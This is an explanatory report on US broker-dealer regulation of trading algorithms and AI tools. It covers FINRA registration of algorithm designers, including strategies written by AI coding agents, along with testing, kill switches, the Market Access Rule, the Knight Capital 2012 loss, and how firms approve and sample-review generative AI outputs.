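Suppose a firm wants to profit from temporary price gaps between the shares of two oil companies. A strategist decides when the program should buy one and sell the other, and a lead programmer directs the team that writes the code. Both must register, because the strategist is primarily responsible for the program's design and the programmer for its development. The strategist may already be registered from working as a trader. If one person had designed the strategy and written all the code, only that person would need to register.

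The lead programmer's usual boss, perhaps the chief technology officer, does not have to register unless he directs the work day to day. But Rule 3110 requires registered people to have a suitably registered supervisor. FINRA therefore lets the firm assign someone on the trading side to supervise the programmer's algorithm work, while another registered person supervises matters such as outside employment. The firm must document who supervises what. The trading supervisor can even be the strategist who designed the algorithm, who is knowledgeable but may also be the person who most wants the strategy to go live.

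A junior programmer on the same team who codes one of the trading signals under the lead programmer's instructions does not have to register. FINRA expects the lead programmer's knowledge of the rules to influence how the team works. But if the lead programmer leaves and the junior programmer starts deciding how to change the strategy, she becomes primarily responsible for those modifications and the firm must register her, whatever her job title.

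If a firm buys a finished algorithm from a vendor and had no part in creating it, nobody at the firm has to register as its designer. Someone at the firm must still monitor how the algorithm performs, and FINRA requires that person to register as a trader. If the firm significantly modifies the algorithm, the employee who designs and codes the modification must register, according to a table of examples in the National Law Review. If the firm hires the vendor to build an algorithm to order, the employee who directs the vendor must register. The vendor's programmers do not have to, even if they make most of the technical decisions.

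The fourth case is a router that forwards each customer order, complete, to a market. The rule expressly excludes it, so its designer does not have to register. If the designer adds a function that splits large orders or sets their price, the router becomes an algorithmic trading strategy. A router that sends every order whole but chooses among several exchanges is harder to classify. The 2015 notice included choosing the destination among its examples of covered functions, but FINRA dropped the word "destination" from that example in 2016. This suggests that choosing an exchange does not by itself bring a router under the rule, but a firm would be wise to ask FINRA before relying on that reading.

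### When an AI agent writes the code

FINRA does not appear to have ruled on the fifth case, in which an AI coding agent wrote most of the strategy's code. The answer below is an analysis of the rule and the 2016 filing, not FINRA's position.

Suppose the strategist on the oil-company project has no programming team. She describes the strategy to a coding agent, which writes several thousand lines of code, tests them and fixes its own errors. She checks the test results but cannot read the code.

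The strategist very probably must register, but the agent cannot, because the duty applies only to a person associated with a member firm. When programmers write code to someone else's instructions, FINRA treats the person directing them as responsible for development. When an outside company builds a custom algorithm, that person is the member firm's employee who directs the company. The strategist directs the agent in much the same way, so she is responsible for developing the algorithm as well as designing it.

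Nobody has to register as the designer of a vendor's algorithm when the vendor did all the design and development. That exception doesn't apply in this case, because the firm's own employee came up with the strategy and the vendor supplied a general programming tool. It would apply if the firm had bought a finished strategy that the vendor had built with a coding agent.

Whether an employee must register is less certain when the employee contributes almost nothing to the design. A trader could ask an agent to find a profitable pattern in share prices and write a program to exploit it, then approve whatever it produces. Nobody at the firm qualifies if "primarily responsible" means the person who made most of the design decisions, but the trader does if it means the person who has to answer for them. FINRA's purpose favors the second reading, because it wanted one or more people at each firm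 to understand both the strategy and its code well enough to judge whether the result would comply with the rules. FINRA's treatment of committees also supports this reading, since it accepts one designated person as responsible for a design that several others helped create.

Registering the strategist who cannot read code does not fully serve that purpose. She would know that a short sale must be marked as short, but she could only check whether the program does this by testing it. The firm could make a programmer responsible for reviewing the agent's code, and register the programmer too.

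If a coding agent rewrites a strategy's rule for when to buy after launch, that is a significant modification, and a registered person must be responsible for it. The firm therefore can't let the agent release such changes overnight with nobody in charge of them. Retraining a machine-learning model on new data is a less clear case, because it can change how a strategy trades even though nobody has edited the code. FINRA's explanation of a significant modification refers to changes to code, so read literally, it does not cover retraining. That would be odd, since retraining can alter a strategy far more than a new benchmark does. FINRA said only what a significant modification would "generally" be, which leaves it room to include retraining, and a cautious firm would treat major retraining as significant.

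Coding agents may also increase the number of people the rule covers. A research analyst who has never learned to program can now use one to build a working strategy in an afternoon. If the strategy can send orders in shares, the analyst needs the same registration as a professional designer. A firm that looks for designers only in its technology department will miss analysts like this.

### What registration achieves

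Registration makes a designer harder to overlook because the firm has to decide who is primarily responsible for each strategy, and that person must pass the examinations, keep up with the courses and have an assigned supervisor. FINRA could already discipline unregistered staff, since they are associated persons, but a designer who has passed an examination on spoofing cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of it. The rule does not require firms to tell FINRA which strategies each person designed, so a firm needs its own record of who was responsible for each version of a strategy to trace a faulty algorithm to its designer.

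The Series 57 examination tests knowledge of trading and record-keeping rules, and a candidate can pass it without being able to write or review code. Susquehanna was right that many failures call for better controls, since a designer who knows every short-sale rule can still release a program that sends the same order a thousand times.

The registration requirement also does not cover most people who design algorithms outside member firms. One commenter, AK FE Consultants, feared that the proposal would cover outside consultants, and FINRA replied that it applied only to associated persons. A vendor's lead designer may therefore influence trading at dozens of firms without taking the examination. Each firm is responsible for the software it buys, so it has a reason to question its vendors, but a small firm may have little power to make a large vendor answer.

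There seems to be no published study of whether the rule has reduced violations. When the SEC approved it, the agency said only that better education "may reduce" the misconduct FINRA had described. FINRA had asked firms how many people the rule would affect and what it would cost, but nobody sent figures. This makes it hard to test FINRA's prediction that violations would fall or Susquehanna's that good developers would leave. Comparing violations before and after January 2017 would not settle whether the rule reduced them, because any improvement could have come from FINRA's March 2015 guidance on testing and supervising algorithms.

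## Testing, releasing and limiting a trading algorithm

Registration does not prevent faults in an algorithm's code. FINRA's Notice 15-09 advises firms on catching them, from the first code to live trading. The SEC's Market Access Rule limits the damage from faults that get through by requiring firms to check every order before it reaches a market, and a firm can break the rule even if it never sends a bad order.

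FINRA's notice *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* groups its suggestions into five areas: risk assessment, code development, testing, trading systems and compliance. Firms must review and test their algorithms, during development and after launch, and guard against self-trades, but the notice's specific practices, such as risk committees and off switches, are only suggestions. The advice has changed little since 2015, and FINRA's web page *Algorithmic Trading* still listed the same five areas in October 2025.

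### Planning and writing the code

Suppose a firm is developing the strategy that trades on price gaps between two oil companies' shares. FINRA recommends that the firm first assess the risks of its trading as a whole, and suggests using a committee from several departments to do this. It considers these committees most effective when some members come from outside trading. A trader will mostly ask whether the price gap is likely to close. Someone from operations might ask whether the firm can borrow enough shares to sell short, and a risk manager might ask what the program would do if one company received a takeover bid overnight.

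In Behavox Radar's *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*, an interview from about 2018, Thomas Gira, who ran FINRA's market regulation department, gave another reason for involving several departments. Compliance staff are not usually programmers, he said, so they may be unable to supervise algorithms by themselves. But FINRA warns in a footnote to the notice that a committee should not replace oversight by registered staff. If the committee approves the oil strategy, the firm still needs a registered person to supervise it.

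FINRA suggests that firms use a development process that tracks new trading code and material changes to existing code. In this process, someone reviews the test results and approves each release, with lighter approval for smaller changes. FINRA also suggests checking whether staff follow the process, which they may be tempted to skip when a fix is urgent.

The firm should also consider keeping old versions of its code for a reasonable period, depending on its size and the complexity of its trading. If an examiner asks in November why the oil strategy sent a strange order in March, the firm needs the version it was running in March to find out.

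FINRA also recommends a basic written summary of each algorithm, so that supervisors, compliance staff and regulators can understand what it is supposed to do without starting from the code. FINRA does not prescribe a format. For the oil strategy, the summary might read:

> The program trades shares of Company A and Company B. When the ratio of their prices moves more than 2% from its 20-day average, the program buys the cheaper share and sells short the same value of the other. It closes both positions when the ratio returns to the average, or at 3:45 p.m. It never holds more than $5 million of either share.

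A supervisor who sees the program holding $9 million of Company A at 4 p.m. can tell from this summary that something has gone wrong, without knowing how to read code. The same kind of summary works for a machine-learning strategy, because its designers can state what it trades, when it should stop and how much it may hold, even if they cannot explain each trade.

### Testing and releasing it

FINRA suggests that people other than the programmers do the testing. A programmer who never considered that one company's shares might stop trading is unlikely to test for it. FINRA also recommends running significant tests on systems separate from live trading, so that a test order cannot reach a market by accident.

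The tests should show that the main parts of the code work as intended and have no unintended effects, including in fast or falling markets where practicable. For the oil strategy, testers could freeze the price feed for one share and see whether the program keeps trading on the old price. They could also let it buy one share while the market rejects the sale of the other. FINRA suggests keeping records of the tests, their results and fixes for significant defects, and periodically checking that the tests are reliable.

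Gira thought firms were getting better at testing before launch but had more room for improvement afterward. He warned that test environments could give "a false sense of comfort". One reason is that simulations cannot easily reproduce how other traders will respond to the algorithm's orders. He also wanted firms to repeat their tests, because small adjustments add up and markets change.

FINRA suggests that firms validate new code more than once before release. Where feasible, the firm then runs a limited pilot and expands it only as it confirms the results. The oil strategy might trade at most $50,000 of each stock for its first two weeks while the firm watches the account in real time. The pilot needs enough time and varied trading to exercise the parts of the code that matter. The firm would learn little from two quiet weeks about how the program handles a sudden price fall.

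A program that runs on hardware beside a particular exchange, or uses order types that only one exchange offers, may need different controls from one that trades across exchanges.

### Monitoring it and switching it off

FINRA suggests that firms use alerts and reconciliation after launch. Reconciliation means comparing records that should agree, such as the orders a program was supposed to send and those the market received. FINRA also suggests that firms limit the number of outgoing messages, restrict access to the code, and log significant system problems.

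Another suggestion is a kill switch, a way to disable an algorithm, or the platform it runs on, quickly and in as few steps as possible. According to Behavox Radar's interview with Gira, by about 2018 firms typically had controls to stop an algorithm when prices looked wrong or when it was making or losing more money than expected. An unexpectedly large profit is also a warning sign because it may mean the algorithm is trading on faulty data or taking far more risk than its designers planned.

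A kill switch helps only if somebody is willing to use it. The notice does not specify who should have the authority to use it or when, so firms need to settle this in their own procedures. They should also decide what happens to open orders and positions. If an operator stops the oil strategy after it buys one share but before it sells the other, the firm is left with a one-sided bet on oil. An operator who doesn't know how to handle this may hesitate, and a trader paid from the strategy's profits has a further reason to wait.

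A trader may want to get around a limit that blocks a profitable order. FINRA suggests restricting traders' ability to override or evade controls. Many firms use both hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and soft blocks, which hold it until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it. For soft blocks, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends that firms write down the steps for the review, record a reason for each release, and have a supervisor separately check those reasons. Without these safeguards, a trader can defeat the control by releasing every held order with one click.

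Some problems appear only when algorithms interact. Gira described two algorithms at one firm that accidentally traded with each other and inflated the volume in a stock. Each could have passed every test on its own. He also described a program that reacted to its own quotes and produced thousands more in a short time. FINRA therefore suggests compliance monitoring broad enough to catch the combined effects of several algorithms.

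A firm's duty to prevent patterns of self-trades includes monitoring for trades between related algorithms. FINRA generally treats self-trades between unrelated algorithms as genuine. If the oil desk starts a second program that trades the same two companies, the firm should assume that the two programs are related and check whether they are trading with each other.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the Market Access Rule to broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue not registered as an exchange), and to those that give customers this access. The rule does not cover a firm that sends all its orders through another broker-dealer, because the other firm must make the checks.

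The rule covers orders from both people and algorithms, as well as market makers' quotes, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which does not bind the Commission. If any electronic system helps carry out a trade, the pre-trade checks must also be automated. The rule would therefore apply to orders from an AI agent, although FINRA's 2027 oversight report suggests giving agents no access to trading systems, as Almazora reported.

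The full text in LegalFix's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* requires a firm to have a system of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and to keep a written description of the controls.

1. **Limit total exposure.** The firm sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and rejects orders that would exceed them. Where appropriate, it also sets narrower limits, for example for one security or sector. Suppose it allows the oil strategy $10 million. The program already has $8 million in positions and $1 million in open orders, so the system rejects a new order for $1.5 million.
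2. **Reject orders that look like mistakes.** The system rejects orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. It might stop an order to buy a $60 share at $600, or the fiftieth identical order in a second.
3. **Check legal requirements.** The system blocks an order that has not met the rules that apply before entry, such as the rules on short sales, or that involves a security the customer or firm may not trade. Only people and accounts that the firm has approved may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

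The SEC leaves firms to set the dollar thresholds. Its staff expect them to use reasonable business judgment and be ready to show why they chose a threshold, how it meaningfully limits their exposure and how they check that it remains suitable. A firm that normally trades $20 million a day would find it hard to defend a threshold of $1 billion.

The broker-dealer must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. It must be able to monitor them itself, and only it may adjust them during the day, so a customer or an affiliated company cannot raise its own limit. The firm can use software from an exchange or another vendor if the vendor is independent of the customer and the firm does not rely solely on the vendor's assurances. As an exception to exclusive control, a firm may assign some of the legal checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer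 and knows the final customer better, but the firm keeps overall responsibility.

These checks take place before an order enters the market, and they need to be outside the algorithm to be effective. If a limit is part of the algorithm's code, one fault can disable both the strategy and the limit. The rule does not explicitly require separate software, but the SEC has penalized a firm that had no adequate check between its order router and the market. A separate check also doesn't depend on how the strategy works, so it can reject a $50 million order whether the order came from a simple formula, a neural network or a human trader.

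Checks on individual orders can miss a manipulative pattern because each order in it may look normal. A spoofing program might place 100 orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices and cancel them all. The firm has to look for such patterns by reviewing its trading as a whole, usually afterward.

The firm must review its market-access business at least once a year to make sure the controls are effective, and must document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certification is stronger than the Rule 3130 certificate, which covers only the firm's processes.

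### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker-dealer that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a router that took customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled each one by sending smaller child orders to the market. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

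In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag, or marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code in stages on July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the error, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

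At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending automated emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived, so the firm missed almost an hour and a half in which it might have found the fault.

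When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded the fills, but the router did not receive this information.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had Power Peg and the same flag now activated it there too.

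In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The trades covered more than 397 million shares and left Knight with unwanted net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. They also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

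Knight's controls were in the wrong places or did not stop orders. Knight checked customer orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. One control capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unmatched trades went into an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders.

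Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show position limits, generated no automatic alerts and became inaccurate when volume was high. One trading group at Knight had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit or loss, but the firm had not applied a similar control to the router.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, censured it, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. It also found that Knight had marked millions of short sales incorrectly and had not arranged to borrow the shares.

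Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete for about a year, which made the controls harder to review. The chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but should have certified that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

### How soon a limit would have stopped it

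The order's figures can be used to estimate how much an automatic limit would have helped. Adding the purchases and short sales gives a gross exposure of $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, that is an average of about $148 million a minute, or $2.46 million a second. Dividing a limit by this rate shows how long Knight would have taken to reach it. The last column assumes that the loss would have been 6.9% of the total positions, whatever their size.

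| Limit on gross exposure | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $10 million | 4 seconds | $0.7 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |

A $100 million limit would therefore have stopped the router in less than a minute and prevented about 98% of the loss. The timing is approximate because the SEC's order has no minute-by-minute figures, and the positions probably grew more slowly before staff removed the new code from the other seven servers. Even at a quarter of the average rate, Knight would have reached $100 million in under three minutes.

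The limit has to apply to the sum of purchases and short sales. Knight's purchases exceeded its short sales by only $350 million, so a $500 million limit on the difference would not have stopped its trading. If both grew steadily, a $100 million limit on the difference would have taken almost 13 minutes to stop trading, and gross exposure would have reached $1.9 billion by then.

Choosing the right limit is harder for a real business. Knight handled a tenth of US share trading and could not have operated with a firm-wide limit of $2 million. But the $2 million limit it had already chosen for the account that received the faulty trades was reasonable, because that account was meant to hold certain positions only temporarily. Knight needed to connect that limit to the router and set a larger firm-wide limit in case trades went to a different account.

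A manual kill switch is not enough. At the same average rate, Knight would have accumulated about $740 million in positions if staff had needed five minutes to recognize the problem and agree to disconnect the router. An automatic limit works without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

### Matching Knight's failures to FINRA's advice

FINRA published Notice 15-09 two and a half years after Knight's failure, so Knight could not have followed it. But the notice contains suggestions that closely match most of what went wrong.

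| What happened at Knight | Closest practice in Notice 15-09 |
|---|---|
| It moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg | Track material code changes and review test results |
| A technician missed one server and nobody checked | Validate new code more than once before release |
| Staff did not act on 97 emails | Use alerts that quickly show unintended results |
| The router kept filling orders that were already full | Reconcile records and limit outgoing messages |
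| The $2 million account limit could not block orders | Use controls and alerts for the firm's total financial risk |
| Staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading | Provide a quick way to disable the algorithm or platform |
| Staff removed good code from seven servers during the crisis | Require approval for code changes and do significant testing away from live systems |
| After an earlier loss, Knight fixed only the immediate cause | Record significant problems and periodically reassess controls |

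The last row refers to October 2011, when a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards against that mistake but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but the new function presumably had no live orders to handle until the exchange's new program started on August 1. The staged installation was therefore not the kind of pilot that FINRA recommends. A pilot would have sent a small number of the new orders through every server while someone watched the results.

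The match is incomplete because the notice gives no specific advice on removing code a firm no longer uses and does not explain when staff should disconnect a faulty system. The SEC thought Knight needed clear guidance on disconnecting systems.

The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. This is probably true, but easier to see after the failure. A second check would have caught the missed server, and a retest in 2005 would have caught the broken counter. An automatic exposure limit would have reduced the loss from either mistake, or from one nobody had thought of. This is a strong reason to require the limit by law while leaving firms more freedom over how they develop and test their code.

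### Recent findings on market access

Examiners were still finding weak controls more than a decade after Knight. FINRA's January 2025 oversight report described firms that had not set order limits or capital thresholds and firms that relied too heavily on vendors, according to Global Relay's *FINRA releases 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report*. Order limits and capital thresholds are basic requirements of the rule. FINRA's December 2025 report repeated both findings in more detail.

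Some firms had thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, or could not show how they had chosen them. Others let staff raise a limit during the day without approval or a documented reason, and had no adequate procedure for resetting temporary limits. If a firm raises a customer's limit from $10 million to $50 million for one large trade and forgets to lower it, the customer's next software fault can do five times as much damage.

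FINRA also found firms that left some order types out of their price checks, a gap similar to the one in Knight's price control. Firms with several separate control systems sometimes failed to consider them together, so a customer could send too many messages through different connections without any single system showing the total. Some firms let an exchange or trading venue set their financial limits without involving them, so they lacked the direct and exclusive control that the rule requires.

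In a 2026 settlement over similar problems, Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000, partly because until July 2025 the firm had no reasonable system for documenting and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. For shares above $50, the firm's price check used a 5% limit, while the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The firm had no reasonable explanation for the difference.

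In the oversight reports, FINRA describes what its staff found but not how many firms had each problem, so the reports do not show how common these failings are or whether controls have improved since 2012. Gira said in about 2018 that FINRA was seeing fewer breakdowns from faulty code and credited better supervision at many firms, but he gave no figures.

Some firms could not document their annual review and had no list of the systems, controls and thresholds they had examined. Knight's reviews were also weak. Its first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. FINRA now suggests testing controls against different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded stock, and confirming that a hard block stops an order that exceeds the limit.

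## Approving and monitoring a generative AI tool

A firm can use a numerical limit to block a $50 million order automatically, but it has no equally simple way to check whether a generative AI tool has summarized a prospectus correctly. It therefore has to rely more on choosing suitable uses, testing the tool beforehand and reviewing some of its output. FINRA gives general, nonbinding advice on this in Notice 24-09 on generative AI, Notice 21-29 on vendors and the 2026 oversight report.

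### What firms use these tools for

FINRA (2025) listed 14 common ways member firms use generative AI, including drafting documents, answering questions, translating, sorting records and writing code. The most common is summarizing long texts and extracting specific facts from them, such as the fees in a prospectus. Firms have started mainly with internal work, to save time.

Member firms have reported using generative AI at a rate of 25%, but surveys of individual advisers show higher rates of AI use. In spring 2026, 70% of 783 advisers said they actively used at least one AI tool, according to InvestmentNews' *For most advisors, AI turns from threat to competitive necessity*. PLANADVISER's *RIAs Lead Financial Advisers in AI Tool Use* covered another survey, in which 58% of advisers who used AI tools used them to summarize information, 42% used them for investment research, and 40% named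 accuracy as their leading concern.

The 25% and 70% figures measure different things, because FINRA counted firms, many of them very small, while the spring survey counted people, including some at banks and advisory firms, and asked about any AI tool. But part of the gap may come from employees using tools that their firms have not approved or don't know about. Debevoise suggests training staff and giving them approved tools to reduce such use. A broker whose firm offers nothing may paste a customer's documents into a personal chatbot account, where the firm cannot see them. It makes sense for a firm to ask staff what they already use before it writes a policy.

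### What FINRA asks for in Notice 24-09

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) mainly advises firms to evaluate a generative AI tool before deploying it and to make sure they can still comply with the rules that apply to their use of it. Those rules depend on what the firm does with the tool, so approving it for one purpose does not show that it is suitable for another.

A firm needs to consider each use of a generative AI tool separately, even when the software is the same. For example, a firm might license a language model that summarizes documents. If a broker reads a summary to prepare for a meeting, the main concern is whether the summary is accurate. If the broker emails it to a customer, FINRA's standards for communications with the public also apply. If a supervisor uses the model to summarize suspicious trades, the model becomes part of the firm's supervisory system.

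FINRA's rules also cover AI features embedded in products a firm already has. These features are easy to miss because the firm may never have decided to adopt them. For example, if a videoconferencing company adds automatic meeting summaries to its product, a firm that approved the product for video calls two years ago may now be producing written accounts of customer meetings that nobody reviews.

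The notice is only a few pages long and leaves most practical questions unanswered. FINRA did not set a minimum accuracy rate or a number of outputs to review, ask firms to get its approval for each tool, or prohibit any use. It warned that generative AI could affect "virtually every area" of a firm's regulatory obligations, and that other federal and state laws might apply.

### Checking the vendor

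Most firms will buy a generative AI tool rather than build one. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021) explains that a firm must supervise outsourced work if it would have to supervise the same work done in-house. FINRA divides outsourcing into deciding whether to outsource, investigating vendors, bringing the chosen vendor on board and supervising its work. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Outsourcing* (2021), called the result a "procedural roadmap" made from existing obligations.

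FINRA's questions about subcontractors matter particularly for AI because the company that sells a summarization tool often runs it on another developer's language model, and the brokerage firm has no contract with that developer. The firm needs to know who the developer is, what customer information it receives and how long it keeps that information. In the 2026 oversight report, FINRA also suggests a contract term that prohibits putting sensitive data into a vendor's open-source generative AI tool.

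The contract should also require notice of important changes. FINRA suggests this term, along with terms on confidentiality, record retention, regulators' access to records and what happens to the data when the relationship ends. For an AI tool, the contract should say that replacing the underlying model counts as an important change, even if the tool looks the same to users.

FINRA also suggests reviewing a product's default settings. It has disciplined firms whose vendors configured retention periods incorrectly and deleted emails that the firms had to keep. Other firms failed to oversee upgrades to a vendor's automated system for rebalancing accounts and allocating fees, which caused errors and extra charges for customers. These cases did not involve generative AI, but the same failures could easily occur with it.

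A firm can ask a vendor to certify that the vendor has carried out certain checks. This is useful evidence but a poor substitute for testing the tool, since FINRA has disciplined firms for failing to verify information from vendors. A small firm may be unable to negotiate better terms or inspect a large vendor's systems, but it can still test the tool on its own documents, turn off features it does not need and avoid entering customer data. If these measures leave too much risk, the firm should not buy the tool.

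Under FINRA's rules, people at a vendor who do work that requires registration generally count as the firm's associated persons and must register, unless another rule covers the arrangement. For example, if a vendor's employees take over when its chatbot can't handle a request and accept customers' securities orders, the firm needs to check whether those employees must register.

### Approving and testing the tool

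A firm can turn the suggestions in FINRA's 2026 report into a procedure. Suppose a firm wants a tool to summarize prospectuses for its brokers. The brokers may use the summaries to prepare for meetings but may not send them to customers.

FINRA suggests a formal approval process that includes business and technology experts. The head of sales might point out that it would be much worse for the tool to omit a limit on withdrawals than to write a clumsy sentence. An engineer might know that the tool has trouble reading tables in scanned documents. Compliance staff can then work out which rules apply. The approval should state the permitted use, the conditions and the registered principal responsible for supervising that use.

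In 2024, FINRA told firms to evaluate tools before deploying them. Its 2026 report adds that, before testing a tool, firms should consider how they will comply. This addition is sensible because an employee who uploads real customer files to test an unapproved tool has already disclosed them.

FINRA suggests testing privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy but does not explain how. The firm in this example could run the following tests.

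| Concern | Test | Reason to delay release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare summaries of 200 prospectuses with fees, dates and withdrawal limits that staff have already extracted | The tool invents a fee or omits a withdrawal limit |
| Privacy | Enter a fictitious customer's details through one user's account and try to retrieve them through another's | The second user can see the details |
| Reliability | Summarize the same document ten times, then try very long and badly scanned ones | Important figures change, or the tool skips pages without warning |
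| Outdated information | Ask about rules that have changed recently | The tool presents an old rule as current |

The last test is for bias, which FINRA defines to include errors from outdated training data. For instance, by April 2026 the SEC had approved FINRA's plan to replace its day-trading margin rules and remove a $25,000 minimum for customers' accounts. A model trained on older documents could still cite that minimum. The answer would probably sound as confident as a correct one, so a broker who did not know about the change would have no reason to check it.

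The firm should decide what results it will accept before running the tests. Otherwise, a manager eager to launch may see a 4% error rate and decide that it is fine. The acceptable rate also depends on the type of error. A firm might tolerate a few awkward descriptions of a fund's strategy but no invented fees.

A limited release can then reveal problems that the tests missed. FINRA's *Cook on GenAI* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Robert Cook, as writing that FINRA allows time to pilot and refine its own AI tools. The firm could start with ten brokers for a month and ask them to check every summary against the prospectus. It should also plan for outages, because brokers who come to depend on the summaries need enough time to read the documents themselves when the vendor's service fails.

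### Keeping logs and reviewing outputs

FINRA suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs after releasing a tool to confirm that it still works as expected. This may include storing both, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs for errors or bias.

Suppose a broker discovers in June that a summary from March gave the wrong withdrawal fee. With a complete log, the firm can find the document, the prompt, the output and the model version. It can then recheck other summaries from that version and warn the brokers who used them. If the log contains only the final text, the firm may not be able to tell whether the model made the mistake, the broker asked the wrong question or someone uploaded an old prospectus.

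A firm cannot rely on rerunning the prompt instead of keeping the log, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the vendor may have retired the version that made the error.

The logs may contain confidential information, so the firm has to limit who can read them. It must also decide which logs are business records it has to preserve. FINRA says monitoring "may include" storing prompts, but the firm must still follow any recordkeeping rule that applies to a particular prompt or output.

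A reviewer needs the source document and enough time to check the tool's output against it. Someone who reads only the summary can spot bad grammar or an implausible number but will miss a withdrawal limit that the model left out. The firm should record what reviewers checked and found, even when they found no errors, because it needs the total number of reviews to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

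### How many outputs to review

These calculations are an illustration, not a FINRA standard. They assume that the firm picks outputs at random, that errors occur independently, and that the reviewer recognizes every error.

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 0.5% of summaries are wrong, a review of 300 will find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and will find none about 22% of the time.

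If a firm checks 300 summaries and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that the tool's error rate is below about 1%. At a true error rate of 1%, the firm would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample that size. If the tool writes 10,000 summaries a month, nearly 100 could be wrong.

| Outputs reviewed | Chance of finding an error if 0.5% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if the reviewer finds none (95% confidence) |
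|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 78% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% |

For samples of 100 or more, the last column is approximately three divided by the number of outputs. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need to review about 3,000 outputs without finding an error.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 300 falls from 78% to about 70%, and the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample rises to about 1.2%. A firm can measure how many they miss by slipping summaries with known errors into the review queue.

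The results apply only to the kind of work and model version that the firm sampled. If the vendor replaces the model after 250 reviews, the firm should not add 50 from the new version and report a sample of 300. It should also keep random reviews separate from targeted ones. Checking the longest and most complicated prospectuses is a good way to find mistakes but would overstate the error rate for ordinary documents.

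Some practitioners doubt that checking individual outputs is worthwhile. Sarthak Gupta, a model-risk specialist writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, a response to FINRA's 2026 proposal on customer communications, that a firm should instead have to demonstrate control over the system that produces them. Gupta wrote that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, "reviewing any one of them is theater".

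A random sample of several hundred messages provides evidence about the system, and without one a firm would struggle to show that its controls work. Gupta is right that a supervisor can learn almost nothing about the other 9,999 messages from reading one, but this criticism is much stronger against a supervisor who reads five outputs a month and signs a form approving all the outputs.

Sampling is also not enough where a single error could do serious damage. If a tool drafts instructions for moving customers' money, a 0.5% error rate would be unacceptable, so a person should check each instruction before anyone acts on it.

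### When AI does the supervising

Firms can also use generative AI to supervise people, for example by screening employees' emails for signs of insider trading. FINRA's Notice 24-09 covers all uses of generative AI, but its only detailed advice on a firm's procedures concerns tools that are part of the supervisory system. Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024) even treated the notice as a reminder about compliance surveillance.

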